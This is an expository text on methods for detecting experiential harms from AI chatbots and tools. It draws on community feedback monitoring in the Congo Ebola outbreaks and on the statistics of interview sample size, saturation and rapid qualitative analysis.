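In an outbreak, fieldworkers usually study a harm that someone else has already established. Laboratories had identified Ebola before Anoko reached Guéckédou, and her task was to find out why the remedy was failing. With experiential harms from AI, researchers often have to rely on people's accounts to establish that there is a harm at all, which is harder to do with the same interviews.

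An outbreak also happens in a particular place, so a team can drive to the village, ask neighbours whom they trust and return the next morning with better questions. The users of a companion chatbot are scattered across countries, mostly don't know each other and have no elders for a team to consult. A hospital that uses an AI tool, as the pharmacist's does, is more like a village in this respect.

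Outbreak teams share a case definition, a written rule for which symptoms and contacts make someone a suspected, probable or confirmed case. No such rule exists for relationships weakened by a chatbot. Researchers could write a provisional one so that different teams at least count the same thing. For instance, a case could be a person who has stopped confiding in someone close since starting to use the product, if both people notice the change. But Ebola also has a laboratory test, so a swab could settle whether a disputed death was a case. No comparable test could show whether a chatbot caused someone to stop confiding in their partner.

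The virus stayed much the same from one village to the next, but a developer can change a chatbot overnight, so interviews from March may describe a product that nobody can use in June. Interviewers studying chatbot users also lack the decades of earlier fieldwork that Fairhead could draw on among Kissi villagers.

The closest parallel to experiential harms from AI may be the harm that the outbreak response itself caused. Wellcome tells the story of Kondema Kargbo, who was 12 when Ebola reached his household of 22 in Sierra Leone. Most of his relatives died, and he still does not know where many of them are buried. The deaths belong in the epidemic's statistics, but the missing graves are a separate harm that an institution caused while its own figures were improving. This harm became known because people like Kargbo described it.

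## Community feedback as continuous monitoring in the Congo Ebola outbreak

A three-week interview study will miss concerns that arise after it ends. During the Ebola outbreak in eastern Congo from 2018 to 2020, the Red Cross tried to catch such concerns through community feedback, continuously recording people's unprompted comments and coding them for decision-makers. The Congolese Red Cross ran the system with the International Federation of Red Cross and Red Crescent Societies (IFRC) and the US CDC, which had built something similar for Zika in 2016. Researchers have since studied the comments and what officials did with them.

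The outbreak caused 3,470 confirmed or probable cases and 2,287 deaths, mostly in the province of North Kivu. *New Mixed Methods Approach for Monitoring Community Perceptions of Ebola* (Earle-Richardson, Erlach and colleagues, 2021) describes a region with 140 armed groups, where many people already distrusted the national government. In December 2018 the government excluded several areas from the national elections because of Ebola, which deepened the distrust. For much of the outbreak, WHO led its operations from hundreds of miles away, so senior staff presumably had few chances to hear from residents directly.

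### From the doorstep to a weekly report

More than 800 volunteers took part across 29 health zones, the districts into which Congo divides its health services. They worked in pairs, usually in groups of eight to ten under a team leader and a field supervisor. Three days a week they met the supervisor to go over the main messages about Ebola and find out which area to visit. Each pair called at 15 homes. One volunteer explained the basics of the disease and answered questions, while the other wrote down anything anyone said about Ebola. If all 800 had gone out at once, they would have reached about 6,000 homes, but the number working rose and fell with the epidemic and the fighting.

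The volunteers asked no set questions, so residents could raise issues that no survey designer had thought of. But each conversation began with health advice from a member of the response, and a visit about vaccines would tend to prompt remarks about vaccines. Family members could also hear one another. Home visits reach people who would never call a complaints line, and AI companies miss such people too. A woman who has stopped confiding in her partner is unlikely to write to the chatbot's support desk, and she is probably even less likely to tell a visitor while her partner is in the room.

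*Bringing community perspectives to decision-making in the Ebola response* (Baggio, Camara and Prue, 2019) quotes a resident of Butembo who complained in October 2018 that "cement is being buried instead of the person". A volunteer would have written this on a paper form with five sections: statements (including rumours, beliefs and observations), questions, suggestions, appreciation, and anything else. If three neighbours said the same thing, the volunteer could write the comment once and add a multiplier of 3. This saved time when several people were talking at once, but the volunteer had to decide whether fear of an empty coffin and fear of stolen organs counted as the same comment.

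The supervisor collected the forms, and data managers typed the comments into an Excel spreadsheet. A coder then chose a label for the cement comment from a drop-down menu. Three groups had spent several months building the codebook behind that menu. The volunteers knew local politics and customs, IFRC staff knew what information decision-makers could use, and CDC staff knew how to design a coding system.

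At first CDC staff in Atlanta translated the comments from French and coded them. Later they trained volunteers and IFRC staff in Congo to do the first round of coding in French. CDC coders then reviewed every label, and senior CDC coders reviewed 20 per cent. The partners settled disagreements and adjusted the codebook in weekly calls. This was a thorough check for so many comments, but it did not measure coder agreement, because the reviewers corrected existing labels instead of coding the comments from scratch. It also could not restore what had been lost earlier, since volunteers often paraphrased and some comments went through two translations before a reviewer saw them.

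CDC produced more than 80 rapid reports, which mostly counted comments by type and topic, and 23 "deep dives" into particular subjects. People chose the labels for the comments, and Excel functions assembled the counts and searched the text. Every Sunday the IFRC also prepared a local summary of the past week for Monday meetings. But a focus group participant in Goma, where officials coordinated the response, said that analyses from CDC in Atlanta took about a week to arrive, so the Goma team had begun to analyse comments itself first. The remark comes from *Ebola outbreaks, community needs, response priorities* (McKay, 2022), a doctoral thesis that includes the main study of how leaders used the feedback.

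The comments were not linked to a person or household. This protected people who criticised the authorities in a war zone and kept the forms simple. It also meant nobody could go back to the family in Butembo to ask what they had seen or tell them what had changed.

### What residents said

Earle-Richardson and colleagues analysed 292,232 comments from August 2018 to February 2020. Four health zones, Beni, Mabalako, Katwa and Butembo, supplied 78 per cent of them. Some comments dealt with more than one subject, so coders applied 315,820 labels in all. About 35 per cent were statements, 29 per cent questions and 27 per cent suggestions, and nearly all the rest were thanks. The analysts grouped the labels into themes, of which these were the five largest:

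| Theme | Labels | Share | Examples of codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The epidemic, and whether Ebola is real | 56,672 | 18% | Questions about the epidemic (13,110); Ebola does not exist (6,574) |
| Diagnosis and treatment | 47,175 | 15% | Improve health care (10,747); mistrust of treatment centres (7,694) |
| Vaccines and vaccination | 36,093 | 11% | Expand or change the programme (14,106); suspicions about the vaccine (7,149) |
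| The response and its staff | 33,319 | 11% | Questions about how the response works (11,152); general thanks (6,996) |
| Profit and politics | 30,606 | 10% | Ebola is a "business" (12,771); Ebola is a political tool (9,652) |

Volunteers didn't sample homes systematically, so the shares describe the comments, not the population. In side-by-side comparisons, community feedback has also tended to be more negative than surveys of the same areas. Still, many comments asked for help rather than refusing it. Requests to expand or change vaccination outnumbered suspicions about the vaccine by about two to one. Requests for handwashing stations, which fell outside the five themes, came up 15,218 times, more than twice as often as the claim that Ebola did not exist.

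The codebook grouped comments about Ebola as a "business" with rumours. In these comments, residents said that response workers were growing rich and did not want the outbreak to end. An official who read them as rumours would have tried to correct them. Dewulf, Mushagalusa Ciza and colleagues (2020) note in *Collective approaches to risk communication and community engagement in the Ebola response* that later allegations of fraud and corruption partly bore out the residents' claims. McKay adds that journalists and internal United Nations reports found significant corruption and sexual abuse by many kinds of response staff. Some of the 12,771 comments therefore pointed to real misconduct, even if others were guesses. A developer that classifies its users' suspicions as misinformation could make the same mistake.

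Sexual abuse is not among the leading codes, which is unsurprising because few victims would tell one response worker, in front of their family, that another had abused them. Aid agencies set up a separate network on sexual exploitation in October 2019, but Dewulf and colleagues found that its coordinator did not attend the meetings on community feedback. A large number of comments on other subjects does not show that harms like this are absent.

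Other publications give quite different totals for the same system. *Using Community Feedback to Guide the COVID-19 Response in Sub-Saharan Africa* (Erlach, Nichol and colleagues, 2021) reports that volunteers recorded more than a million comments, while Dewulf and colleagues mention more than 600,000 "data points". Part of the difference arises because Earle-Richardson and colleagues kept only comments from health zones with an Ebola case in the previous 30 days, and stopped at February 2020, four months before the outbreak ended. This can't explain all of it, because McKay gives a total of about 300,000 for all 29 zones up to June 2020. Some totals may count a comment with a multiplier of 3 as three comments, or count several entries for each comment. Eva Erlach of the IFRC co-wrote both the Earle-Richardson paper and the one reporting a million comments, so the two probably differ in what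 they count. Earle-Richardson and colleagues' filtered figure is safer to use, since its dates and places are known.

### Body bags and vaccination

Two changes to the response are the best test of whether acting on comments made a difference. The first concerned burials. Relatives wanted to see that the body in the bag was their family member. Some believed that burial teams had removed body parts to sell and filled the bags with rocks or dirt. By early February 2019 the Red Cross had acquired transparent bags in response to these comments, according to Baggio and colleagues. It had also changed its procedure to let relatives put on protective clothing and join the burial team. A programme coordinator later told McKay that the new bag had a window over the face.

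The other change was to who could be vaccinated. The response used ring vaccination, which offers the vaccine to a patient's contacts and to the contacts of those people. This uses vaccine efficiently, but it can look like favouritism to a neighbour outside the ring. Residents asked why the teams didn't vaccinate everyone. In June 2019 the response made a wider group of possible contacts eligible, and vaccinations in Beni rose steeply that summer.

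Earle-Richardson and colleagues plotted each topic's share of weekly comments in the four busiest zones, averaged over four weeks, alongside the number of Ebola cases. Comments about response activities generally rose when cases rose, presumably because more teams were at work. But beliefs that teams mutilated bodies or stole organs became less common over time, and requests for wider vaccination fell slightly. The other three zones showed much the same pattern as Beni, except that vaccination requests jumped in Mabalako in May 2019, along with a sudden rise in cases. That jump came before eligibility was widened, so it isn't evidence against the policy.

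The researchers suggest that the new bags and the wider eligibility eased these concerns, but they call the analysis exploratory. They looked for marked changes in the graphs and then searched the history of the response for possible explanations, without having predicted which topics would decline. With many topics and a year and a half of comments, some topic is likely to decline after some reform by chance.

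A before-and-after pattern is still useful, because the case for the transparent bags would be weaker if talk of stolen organs had stayed as common. The decline also occurred in several zones, which makes a purely local cause less likely. But the pattern can't separate the effect of the bags from the effects of other changes over the same months. Relatives could now join the burial team, and volunteers had spent weeks explaining the procedure at people's homes. Some residents may have stopped repeating a complaint they had already made three times. And if the bags were in use by February 2019, there were at most about five months of earlier comments to compare with.

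Shares are also hard to compare over time, because a topic's share of comments can fall without anyone changing their mind. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40 of 400 comments in one week concern stolen organs. If volunteers hear the same 40 a month later among 800 comments, the share falls from 10 to 5 per cent. The volunteers also moved around as the outbreak spread, so the people who commented in June were not the people who had commented in January.

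Introducing the bags at different times in different places would have given stronger evidence. If they had reached Beni two months before Katwa, and talk of stolen organs had fallen first in Beni and then in Katwa, coincidence would be a poor explanation. Holding back better burials for the sake of a comparison would be hard to justify, but supplies seldom reach every district on the same day, so a log of when each zone received the bags might have been enough.

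Many residents believed that patients always died in the treatment centres, or that staff killed them. The response arranged guided tours and asked survivors to talk about their recovery, but comments about mistrust of the centres showed no clear decline. In Katwa and Butembo they became more common in April and May 2019, as cases rose suddenly and people attacked responders. The tours mostly explained what was already there, whereas the transparent bags and wider eligibility gave residents something they had asked for. Three examples are too few to prove that concessions work better than explanations, but they are consistent with what happened with Ebola burials in Guinea.

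### Whether leaders used the feedback

The people who built the system report that it led to many changes. Volunteers received written answers to common questions, and public updates began to include a section on community feedback. Response leaders hired more local health workers, involved Ebola survivors and traditional healers, and reduced the number of vehicles, which had made the response conspicuous. By mid-2019 the health ministry and WHO had added continuous feedback to their strategic plan. Earle-Richardson and colleagues cite field reports of more than 25 actions to which the comments contributed. The comments may not have been the only cause of these actions, since leaders were also hearing from social scientists and their own field teams.

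"The response is like a big ship", a study by McKay and colleagues, looked at this more closely. In November 2019 the researchers spent two weeks in Goma and in Beni, an early centre of the outbreak. They held about 30 interviews with people from the health ministry, the Red Cross, UN agencies, charities and funders, and ran focus groups with Red Cross volunteers. They also read strategy documents, watched volunteers collect comments and sat in on eight meetings. Two researchers then coded the transcripts and notes.

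They found that most leaders of the response were doctors or epidemiologists, who trusted numbers more than quotations. Staff who presented the feedback learned to report how often a complaint came up, which got more attention. One area coordinator in Beni wanted volunteers to select people at random, because otherwise they might keep hearing from the same ones. That objection is fair if the comments are treated as an opinion poll, but it is a weak reason to ignore a complaint about an empty coffin, which an official could check after hearing it once.

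Relying on counts could also delay the response. A coordinator in Beni said that complaints had to become flagrant before decision-makers took notice, and that they paid more attention as resistance grew. In a region where health workers were being attacked, people could die while decision-makers waited for more complaints. A company that ranked harms by the number of users who mentioned them would run a similar risk, because it might never act on a harm that was rare but severe.

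The source of the evidence also affected how leaders received it. Officials thought of the Red Cross as an organisation that buried the dead and sent out volunteers, not as a source of data. A foreign adviser in Goma said that attitudes changed once people knew that CDC was doing the analysis, although the comments themselves were no different. Leaders also tended to see feedback as the communication team's responsibility. One specialist said that other teams saw it as "touchy-feely stuff", and another said that they took it as an accusation.

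Even leaders who accepted the evidence were slow to act on it. A programme coordinator in Beni compared the response to a big ship that turns long after the rudder moves. One revision of the public messages took from May to August because it needed a workshop, several drafts and government approval. More seriously, teams burned people's belongings when disinfecting their homes, and the policy took many months to change even though responders had long known that it enraged families. New health zones also had the same problems as earlier ones. McKay and colleagues call this "evidentiary inertia", meaning that even plentiful and credible evidence fails to change a response this large, with so many organisations to persuade.

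Burials were the main exception, because the Red Cross heard the complaints and also helped to lead that part of the response, so it could change the procedure. It let families watch a relative being dressed and placed in the body bag. If a test showed that the person had not had Ebola, the family could take the body and bury it themselves, wearing gloves that the team provided and later collected. Burial teams were hearing the same requests directly from families, which strengthened the case for these changes. The security team was also keen to see the comments, because a rise in threats could affect where it was safe to send staff. In other parts of the response, change was more likely when the relevant team's head helped to analyse the comments and write the recommendation.

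These findings call for some caution. Many senior leaders were too busy to be interviewed, so much of what the study says about their attitudes comes from people who were trying to persuade them. Because of the insecurity, the researchers interviewed no residents who had given feedback. They also focused on formal decisions and may have missed small adjustments that volunteers made on the spot. The IFRC hosted the research and employed four of the seven authors, though not the two who analysed the interviews. But these ties gave the team more reason to exaggerate the system's success than its failures, which makes the criticism fairly convincing.

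Dewulf and colleagues reached a similar view from interviews with 54 people. Many of the response's technical teams did not regularly attend the feedback meetings, and people in Goma still saw the system as belonging to the Red Cross. They also cite a survey in Beni, about a year into the outbreak, in which only 34 per cent of respondents knew how to give feedback or make a complaint, and 19 per cent believed that responders took their opinion into account. By then, volunteers had been writing down comments in the area for most of a year. Some residents may not have realised that a chat on the doorstep counted as feedback, and others may have seen nothing change after giving their views.

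### Tracking the recommendations

A separate group, the social science cell, tried to make sure that findings were not forgotten after a meeting. It began in January 2019 and studied behaviour and attitudes during the outbreak. From mid-2019 it worked with the IFRC to check its results against the feedback comments. The cell presented its findings to the general coordination meeting and to each technical team, but the teams wrote the recommendations themselves. The idea was that teams would be more willing to carry out their own plan and would know whether it was feasible.

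An online tool called MONITO then tracked actions by study, type of response measure and place, according to Mobula, Samaha and colleagues (2020) in *Recommendations for the COVID-19 Response at the National Level*. An official could in principle look up a study of vaccination in Beni and see whether the vaccination team had done what it had promised. When Dewulf and colleagues were writing, the communication and community engagement team was responsible for about half of the current recommendations. This suggests that many findings still went to staff who dealt with messages rather than those who ran treatment or disinfection.

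The Red Cross feedback meetings also tracked their recommendations, but the technical teams had not committed to acting on them. Without that commitment, a tracker can show that a recommendation is overdue, but nobody has to explain why.

More than 25 actions were documented, but the number of recommendations is missing, so the completion rate is unknown. Twenty-five actions would be an excellent result for 30 recommendations but a poor one for 300. Even a known rate could mislead, because teams that write their own recommendations can choose easy ones, and a tracker may count a new leaflet and an end to burning people's belongings as one action each. A more informative record would include how serious each problem was, how long the change took, and whether people stopped complaining afterwards.

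### COVID-19 and the outbreaks of 2025 and 2026

When COVID-19 reached Africa, the IFRC adapted the forms, spreadsheets and codebook within months. By December 2020, 40 of the 48 national Red Cross and Red Crescent societies that were able to respond in sub-Saharan Africa had collected and shared feedback. Erlach and colleagues describe this work as an extension of the first system to analyse such comments at scale and in real time during an epidemic. Skrip, Bedson and colleagues (2020) also analysed feedback from an earlier epidemic, but only retrospectively, in *Unmet needs and behaviour during the Ebola response in Sierra Leone*.

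Lockdowns made home visits impossible in some places, so volunteers also gathered comments through WhatsApp groups, Facebook and radio phone-ins. Between January and October 2020, 25 countries shared more than 110,000 comments, and 15 others sent summaries. Congo supplied 83 per cent of the comments, Cameroon 10 per cent and Sierra Leone 2 per cent. That leaves roughly 5,500 for the other 22 countries, an average of about 250 each. The regional office weighted countries differently to stop Congo from dominating the results, but weighting can't recover the views missing from countries that sent very few comments.

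The comments led to some practical help. In Cameroon, people kept telling volunteers that they could not wash their hands without water. The Red Cross raised this with the national COVID-19 committee, and two boreholes and several water tanks followed. In South Sudan, the Red Cross passed on complaints that the police ignored mask rules, and gave the police masks. But the weaknesses seen in eastern Congo remained. The forms rarely linked a comment to the speaker's age or sex, and the people who commented changed from week to week, which made trends hard to interpret. Other parts of the response still often left the communication staff to deal with feedback.

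In 2025, Ebola broke out around Bulape, elsewhere in Congo. The IFRC reported that about 460 volunteers had joined the response and that it planned to recruit another 510. By 24 November, the IFRC had counted 379 items of community feedback, 159 focus group discussions and 236,882 people reached by health activities, or about one recorded item for every 625 people reached. The outbreak was much smaller than the one in North Kivu, and the focus groups probably captured much more feedback, but volunteers must still have left most of what they heard unrecorded.

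The outbreak that began in Ituri province in May 2026 is far larger. *One Health preparedness for Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (Shao, Liu and Zhou, 2026) reports 5,584 confirmed cases and 2,680 deaths in Congo by 23 August. In June, *Rapid Synthesis of Social and Behavioural Science learnings on Ebola* (2026) urged responders to start tracking rumours and anxieties at once, especially because any vaccine would have to be tested during the outbreak. Volunteers were already going door to door in Mongbwalu, where the outbreak was first identified. Reuters' *Volunteers go door-to-door in Congo to tackle Ebola rumors, aid network says* (2026) describes mixed reactions from residents.

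Burials again caused some of the earliest trouble. On 21 May, residents of Rwampara burned down a hospital facility for suspected patients after what IFRC's *Operation update #1* (2026) calls misunderstandings about burial rules. The Red Cross had changed its burial practices in North Kivu seven years earlier because of similar anger. In the first 100 days of the new outbreak, 12 Red Cross volunteers were injured in 11 violent incidents (Anderson, 2026, *Violence Against Ebola Responders Mounts In DRC As Red Cross Condemns Attacks*).

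Lack of money for the Red Cross appeal is not an obvious explanation. The appeal was 63 per cent funded in mid-June, and IFRC's *Operation update #2* (2026) put it at 107 per cent in mid-July, though against a slightly lower target. These totals don't show how much went to feedback, or whether cuts at other agencies reduced the kind of expert help that CDC gave in 2018. The headline figures in the July update measure how much the Red Cross told people, which is easier to count than what it learned from them. They include 616,135 people reached with health information and 628 burial alerts, but no count of comments received.

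The International Rescue Committee's *DRC*, a press release about a survey during the 2026 outbreak, reports that nearly all respondents had heard of Ebola, but 85 per cent said mistrust of the response teams would keep them from seeking care. Residents may therefore not need more information. Continuous feedback could help responders learn why residents mistrust them. Shao and colleagues conclude that experience in Congo supports structured feedback and tracking actions, but that the studies do not estimate their effect on infections or deaths.

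## What small samples can detect and what speed costs

The feedback system in eastern Congo had more than 800 volunteers, but in most interview studies a few researchers talk to a few dozen people. A company might interview 30 users of a companion chatbot, hear nothing alarming and conclude that the product does little harm. The reliability of that conclusion depends mainly on how common the harm is and whether the people who have suffered it say so.

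### The chance of interviewing one affected person

Suppose a share p of users have had a certain experience. If a researcher picks one user at random, the chance that this person has not had it is 1 − p. If the researcher picks n users independently, the chance that none of them has had it is 1 − p multiplied by itself n times. In every other case the sample includes at least one affected person, so

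$$P(\text{at least one}) = 1 - (1-p)^n$$

With 30 interviews, a researcher has about a 96 per cent chance of including at least one person who has had an experience shared by 10 per cent of users, but only a 26 per cent chance if 1 per cent have had it. To be 95 per cent sure of including such a person, the researcher needs 299 interviews at a prevalence of 1 per cent and 2,995 at 0.1 per cent. Dividing 3 by the prevalence, as a proportion, gives nearly the same numbers of interviews.

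The formula can also be used to estimate how common an experience could be when no one in the sample has had it. If none of 30 randomly chosen users has had the experience, its prevalence could still be as high as 9.5 per cent, because at that level a sample of 30 would include no one affected about one time in twenty. For a chatbot with ten million users, 9.5 per cent is 950,000 people.

Researchers often want more than one account before they report a pattern. If a harm affects 10 per cent of people, the chance that 30 interviews include at least two of those affected is 82 per cent, but it falls to under 4 per cent if the harm affects 1 per cent. A team that drops anything only one person mentions therefore loses most of its small chance of detecting a rare harm. If the harm is serious, a single account is reason enough to look for others.

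### When people don't recognise the harm or don't mention it

The woman who no longer tells her partner about her days may blame work, or she may recognise the real cause and not mention it. Let q be the chance that an affected person recognises the experience and tells the interviewer about it. A random interview then produces an account with probability pq, which replaces p in the formula. The last two columns of this table assume, purely for illustration, that q = 0.2.

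| Prevalence | Chance with 30 interviews | Interviews for 95% certainty | Chance with 30, if one in five tells | Interviews for 95%, if one in five tells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 96% | 29 | 45% | 149 |
| 1% | 26% | 299 | 6% | 1,497 |
| 0.1% | 3% | 2,995 | 0.6% | 14,978 |

When pq is small, doubling q helps about as much as doubling the number of interviews, and it may be much cheaper. To raise q, an interviewer could interview the woman without her partner present and ask about her evenings rather than whether a chatbot has harmed her. For the pharmacist who hasn't noticed a loss of skill, q is close to zero, so 3,000 interviews would do little better than 30.

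The formula applies only if the interviews are independent, and they often aren't. Suppose an AI tool causes trouble on one hospital ward in ten, and everyone on those wards notices. Thirty interviews on 30 different wards would have a 96 per cent chance of finding the trouble. Thirty interviews on three wards would have only a 27 per cent chance, because the ten colleagues on each ward would all report the same thing. Recruiting users through their friends has a similar effect.

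The formula also leaves out false alarms. Some people will blame a chatbot for a change that had another cause, and a larger sample will include more of them too.

### Looking for people who are likely to be affected

Researchers can improve the odds by purposive sampling, which means choosing people who are likely to be able to describe the experience being studied. Suppose 1 per cent of all users have withdrawn from a partner, but 10 per cent of those who talk to the chatbot for more than two hours a day have done so. Interviewing 30 of these heavy users instead of 30 random users would raise the chance of including at least one person who has withdrawn from 26 to 96 per cent.

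van Rijnsoever (2017), in *(I Can’t Get No) Saturation*, used simulations to compare ways of choosing whom to interview next. In one, the choice was random. In the other two, each new source added at least one new code, or as many new codes as possible. The random method needed significantly more interviews to observe every code once. The other two are somewhat idealised, though, since a researcher can't know in advance that the next person will add something new.

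Researchers can't estimate prevalence from a purposive sample. Suppose they recruit on a forum for people trying to give up chatbots, and 18 of 30 interviewees describe withdrawing from someone close. The share among all users could be 0.1 per cent or 20 per cent, because the researchers don't know how many unaffected users never visit the forum. Another 300 interviews there would make the forum's figure more precise but wouldn't help them estimate the share among all users.

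The method also relies on a guess about who is affected. A team that expects the harm to fall on lonely young men may never speak to a retired widow. Researchers can reduce this risk by sampling for variety. In their COVID-19 research, Vindrola-Padros and colleagues selected 130 staff in three British hospitals to cover different professions and levels of training. A study of chatbots could include people who have stopped using the product, and users' partners, who may have noticed a change that the user has not.

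### Why saturation says little about rare harms

Qualitative researchers rarely choose a sample size with the detection formula. They more often stop at saturation, an idea Glaser and Strauss introduced in the late 1960s. *Setting health research priorities using the CHNRI method* reports that methodologists have since proposed anywhere from 15 to 60 interviews, usually without a clear justification.

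In the best-known test of saturation, published in 2006, Guest, Bunce and Johnson reanalysed 60 interviews with women in two West African countries and found saturation by the twelfth. *Characterising and justifying sample size sufficiency in interview-based studies* reports their warning that the interviewees were fairly similar and the aims focused, so broader studies would probably need more interviews. Hagaman and Wutich later found that themes common to several sites in different cultures took 20 to 40 interviews.

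Hennink and Kaiser reviewed empirical tests of saturation in 2022 and found that studies typically reached it within 9 to 17 interviews, mostly with similar participants and narrow aims. *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* recommends a similar 12 to 20 interviews for a relatively homogeneous group. It also describes an alternative called "information power", by which a study needs fewer people if its question is narrow and its participants know the subject well. Squire, Giombi and colleagues note in *Determining an Appropriate Sample Size for Qualitative Interviews* (2024) that most research on saturation has used face-to-face interviews. The numbers may therefore not apply to chatbot users interviewed online.

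These findings are believable for common themes. A theme that half of all users would raise is almost certain to come up in 12 interviews. The chance falls to 46 per cent for a theme that one user in 20 would raise, and to 11 per cent for one that only one in 100 would raise. Twelve interviews can therefore cover the common themes and still miss nearly all the rare harms. In van Rijnsoever's simulations, too, the number of interviews needed for saturation depended more on the average chance of observing each code than on the number of codes.

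A study can follow a formal stopping rule and still miss rare experiences. Francis and colleagues proposed analysing an initial set of interviews, for example ten, and stopping once three more in a row add nothing new. If 1 per cent of people would report an experience, there is a 97 per cent chance that it won't come up in those three interviews and an 88 per cent chance that it won't come up in any of the 13.

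*A simple method to assess and report thematic saturation in qualitative research* (Guest, Namey and Chen, 2020) describes a rule that researchers can apply during or after a study. They divide the number of new themes in the latest few interviews by the number in the first few, and stop when the ratio is low enough. This makes claims of saturation easier to check, but it gives every theme equal weight, so the first mention of suicidal thoughts counts no more than the first complaint about the app's colours. A team looking for harm should keep interviewing after any serious new theme, even if the ratio is low enough to stop.

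### Fast and slow analysis of the same interviews

Speed also affects what researchers learn from their interviews. Rapid analysts usually summarise each interview in a template, while in-depth analysts code the full transcript. The best way to measure the loss is to analyse the same interviews both ways, but few researchers have done so. *Approaches to enabling rapid evaluation of innovations in health and social care* found only four comparisons of rapid and slower methods, three of which concerned qualitative analysis.

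One of the most detailed comparisons of rapid and detailed analysis comes from a home birth service in England. In *Can rapid approaches to qualitative analysis deliver timely, valid findings*, Taylor, Henshall and colleagues (2018) had two teams work separately on the same interviews and documents. The rapid team spent about an hour on each transcript and noted the main issues on a one-page template. This took 48 hours, including setting up the template, compared with 118.5 for the team that coded in detail. But the rapid team then spent 52 hours writing up its results, compared with 8 for the other team, so it saved a modest amount of time overall (100 hours against 126.5). The rapid team's members were using the method for the first time and wrote carefully for managers they knew.

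The rapid team's findings covered 79 per cent of the in-depth team's, at least in part, while the in-depth team's covered 63 per cent of the rapid team's. The missing 21 per cent cannot all be attributed to speed, because the rapid analysts also had clinical backgrounds and had collected the data themselves, while the in-depth analysts had only the documents and transcripts. Through simple oversight, the rapid team missed 17 of the in-depth team's findings and the in-depth team missed 16 of the rapid team's. Two in-depth teams would presumably also miss some of each other's findings, but the study had only one, so it could not measure how many.

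The recommendations differed more. The rapid team missed 18 of the in-depth team's recommendations, including four on training midwives that the researchers later agreed were important. The in-depth team missed only three. But because it lacked local knowledge, it made 15 recommendations that the rapid team considered unsuitable, such as moving the service next to other maternity services, which was impossible at that hospital.

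Other comparisons show closer agreement, partly because the same people did both analyses. *Comparison of rapid vs in-depth qualitative analytic methods from a process evaluation* (Gale, Wu and colleagues, 2019) covers 30 interviews about a scheme to improve opioid prescribing in the US Veterans Health Administration. The themes were consistent across the two analyses, and the in-depth one took 69 days longer. But three of the four in-depth coders had worked on the rapid analysis about six months earlier, so they already knew what the interviews contained.

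In a 2025 comparison, the rapid version used no transcripts. Interviewers in Philadelphia filled in a template during or soon after each interview with a young patient's parent or carer. A second analyst checked the templates against the recordings and summarised them. *Evaluation of a notes-based rapid qualitative analysis method to facilitate implementation* reports that this captured 64 of the 69 themes from coded transcripts of the same ten interviews, and added three that the slower analysis had missed. The result is encouraging, but again the same analyst distilled the themes in both versions.

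The rapid versions lost several kinds of information. Gale and colleagues warn that summaries can show whether something helps or hinders a programme but may not show how strongly. A rapid study of experiential harm could therefore find that users see less of their friends without showing whether they miss one dinner a month or have stopped going out.

A short template can also omit an important subject. Domlyn, Dodge and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the utility of an abbreviated Consolidated Framework for Implementation Research*, tested this with 16 interviews about a suicide prevention programme. They first listed everything that helped or hindered referrals, then tried to fit the list into 14 categories taken from a much longer standard framework. The short version lacked 12 of the 23 categories they eventually needed, including two of the eight that mattered most across the hospitals.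 Eight of the missing 12 concerned the people involved, such as whether patients were able and willing to take part. Domlyn and colleagues noticed these gaps because they had read the notes before applying the categories, but analysts who fill in a template from the start may never notice them.

Other omissions have little to do with speed. The rapid team in England left out two findings about the relationships and performance of people connected with the service. Taylor and colleagues say the team knew about both problems and never discussed leaving them out, but felt it could not "go there" in a report. A company's own researchers could easily do the same if users' accounts pointed to a colleague's decision.

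For rare harms, the time saved may still be worth more than the findings lost, because a team can use that time for more interviews. In *Rapid versus traditional qualitative analysis using the Consolidated Framework for Implementation Research*, Nevedal, Reardon and colleagues (2021) worked 683 hours on about 50 hours of interviews with conventional analysis, and 409.5 hours on a similar amount with the rapid method, which also saved $7,250 in transcription costs. The two sets of interviews were different, so the study can't show what the rapid method missed, but it gives a useful estimate of the time and money saved.

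At those rates, analysing 50 one-hour interviews slowly takes as long as analysing about 83 rapidly. For an experience that 2 per cent of people would report, the larger sample would raise the chance of detection from 64 to 81 per cent if the rapid analysts caught every mention. They will miss some, but their chance of detection would still be higher if they caught more than about 60 per cent of the remarks that only one person makes. None of these comparisons reports that percentage. They count themes, and a summary of the main issues is likely to omit a one-off remark. A simple precaution is to include a space in the template for anything worrying, even if it seems off the subject.

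Researchers can also analyse the same interviews twice, quickly for an urgent decision and more slowly afterwards. A team in Kenya used rapid analysis to prepare a workshop on therapy for children, then coded the interviews in more detail. *Impact of social risk factors on TF-CBT engagement* reports that the team and its local partners wanted nuance that the first analysis had missed. A second analysis is possible only if the researchers keep the recordings or full notes.

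### Harms that take months to appear

The calculations so far hold only if the harm already exists on the day of the interview. But the woman with the chatbot withdrew from her partner over six months. An interview in the first month would have found nothing, and one in the seventh would have relied on her memory of what her evenings used to be like.

A short visit can show a lot about how things work now. In *Using qualitative mixed methods to study small health care organizations* (2014), Phillips, Dwan and colleagues describe sending one researcher to each of 25 Australian general practices for a day. The researchers observed 34 nurses, who averaged 28 separate activities an hour. One nurse had 36 brief exchanges with staff and patients in an hour. A day of observation in a hospital pharmacy would show how often the pharmacist accepts an AI tool's warnings, but not whether the pharmacist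 caught more errors before using the tool.

Figures collected over too short a period can also mislead. In the fourth comparison found by *Approaches to enabling rapid evaluation of innovations in health and social care*, researchers evaluated a health programme in care homes using both a shorter and a longer run of data. The two runs led to different interpretations, and the researchers judged the shorter run likely to be misleading.

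One remedy is repeated short visits or calls. *Operationalizing rapid implementation science for responsive HIV programs* (Kanyike, Reid and colleagues, 2026) describes "periodic reflections", 30-minute calls that researchers hold with programme staff every month or two, using a brief guide to ask about recent events and problems. Researchers could hold similar calls with chatbot users, asking whom they have seen and what they have talked about. Users could also write a few lines in a diary each week. The entries would be dated, and users would write most of them before settling on an explanation for what was happening.

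Suppose that each month 1 per cent of users who have not yet withdrawn from someone close to them begin to do so. In a random group of 30, the chance that at least one has begun to withdraw is 26 per cent after one month and 84 per cent after six. The increase comes from the passage of time, so a single interview in the sixth month would reach the same affected people. Repeated contact improves q, the chance that an affected person recognises the change and describes it. If a woman says in January that she tells her partner everything, and in May that they mostly watch television, the researcher can ask about the difference even if she has not noticed it.

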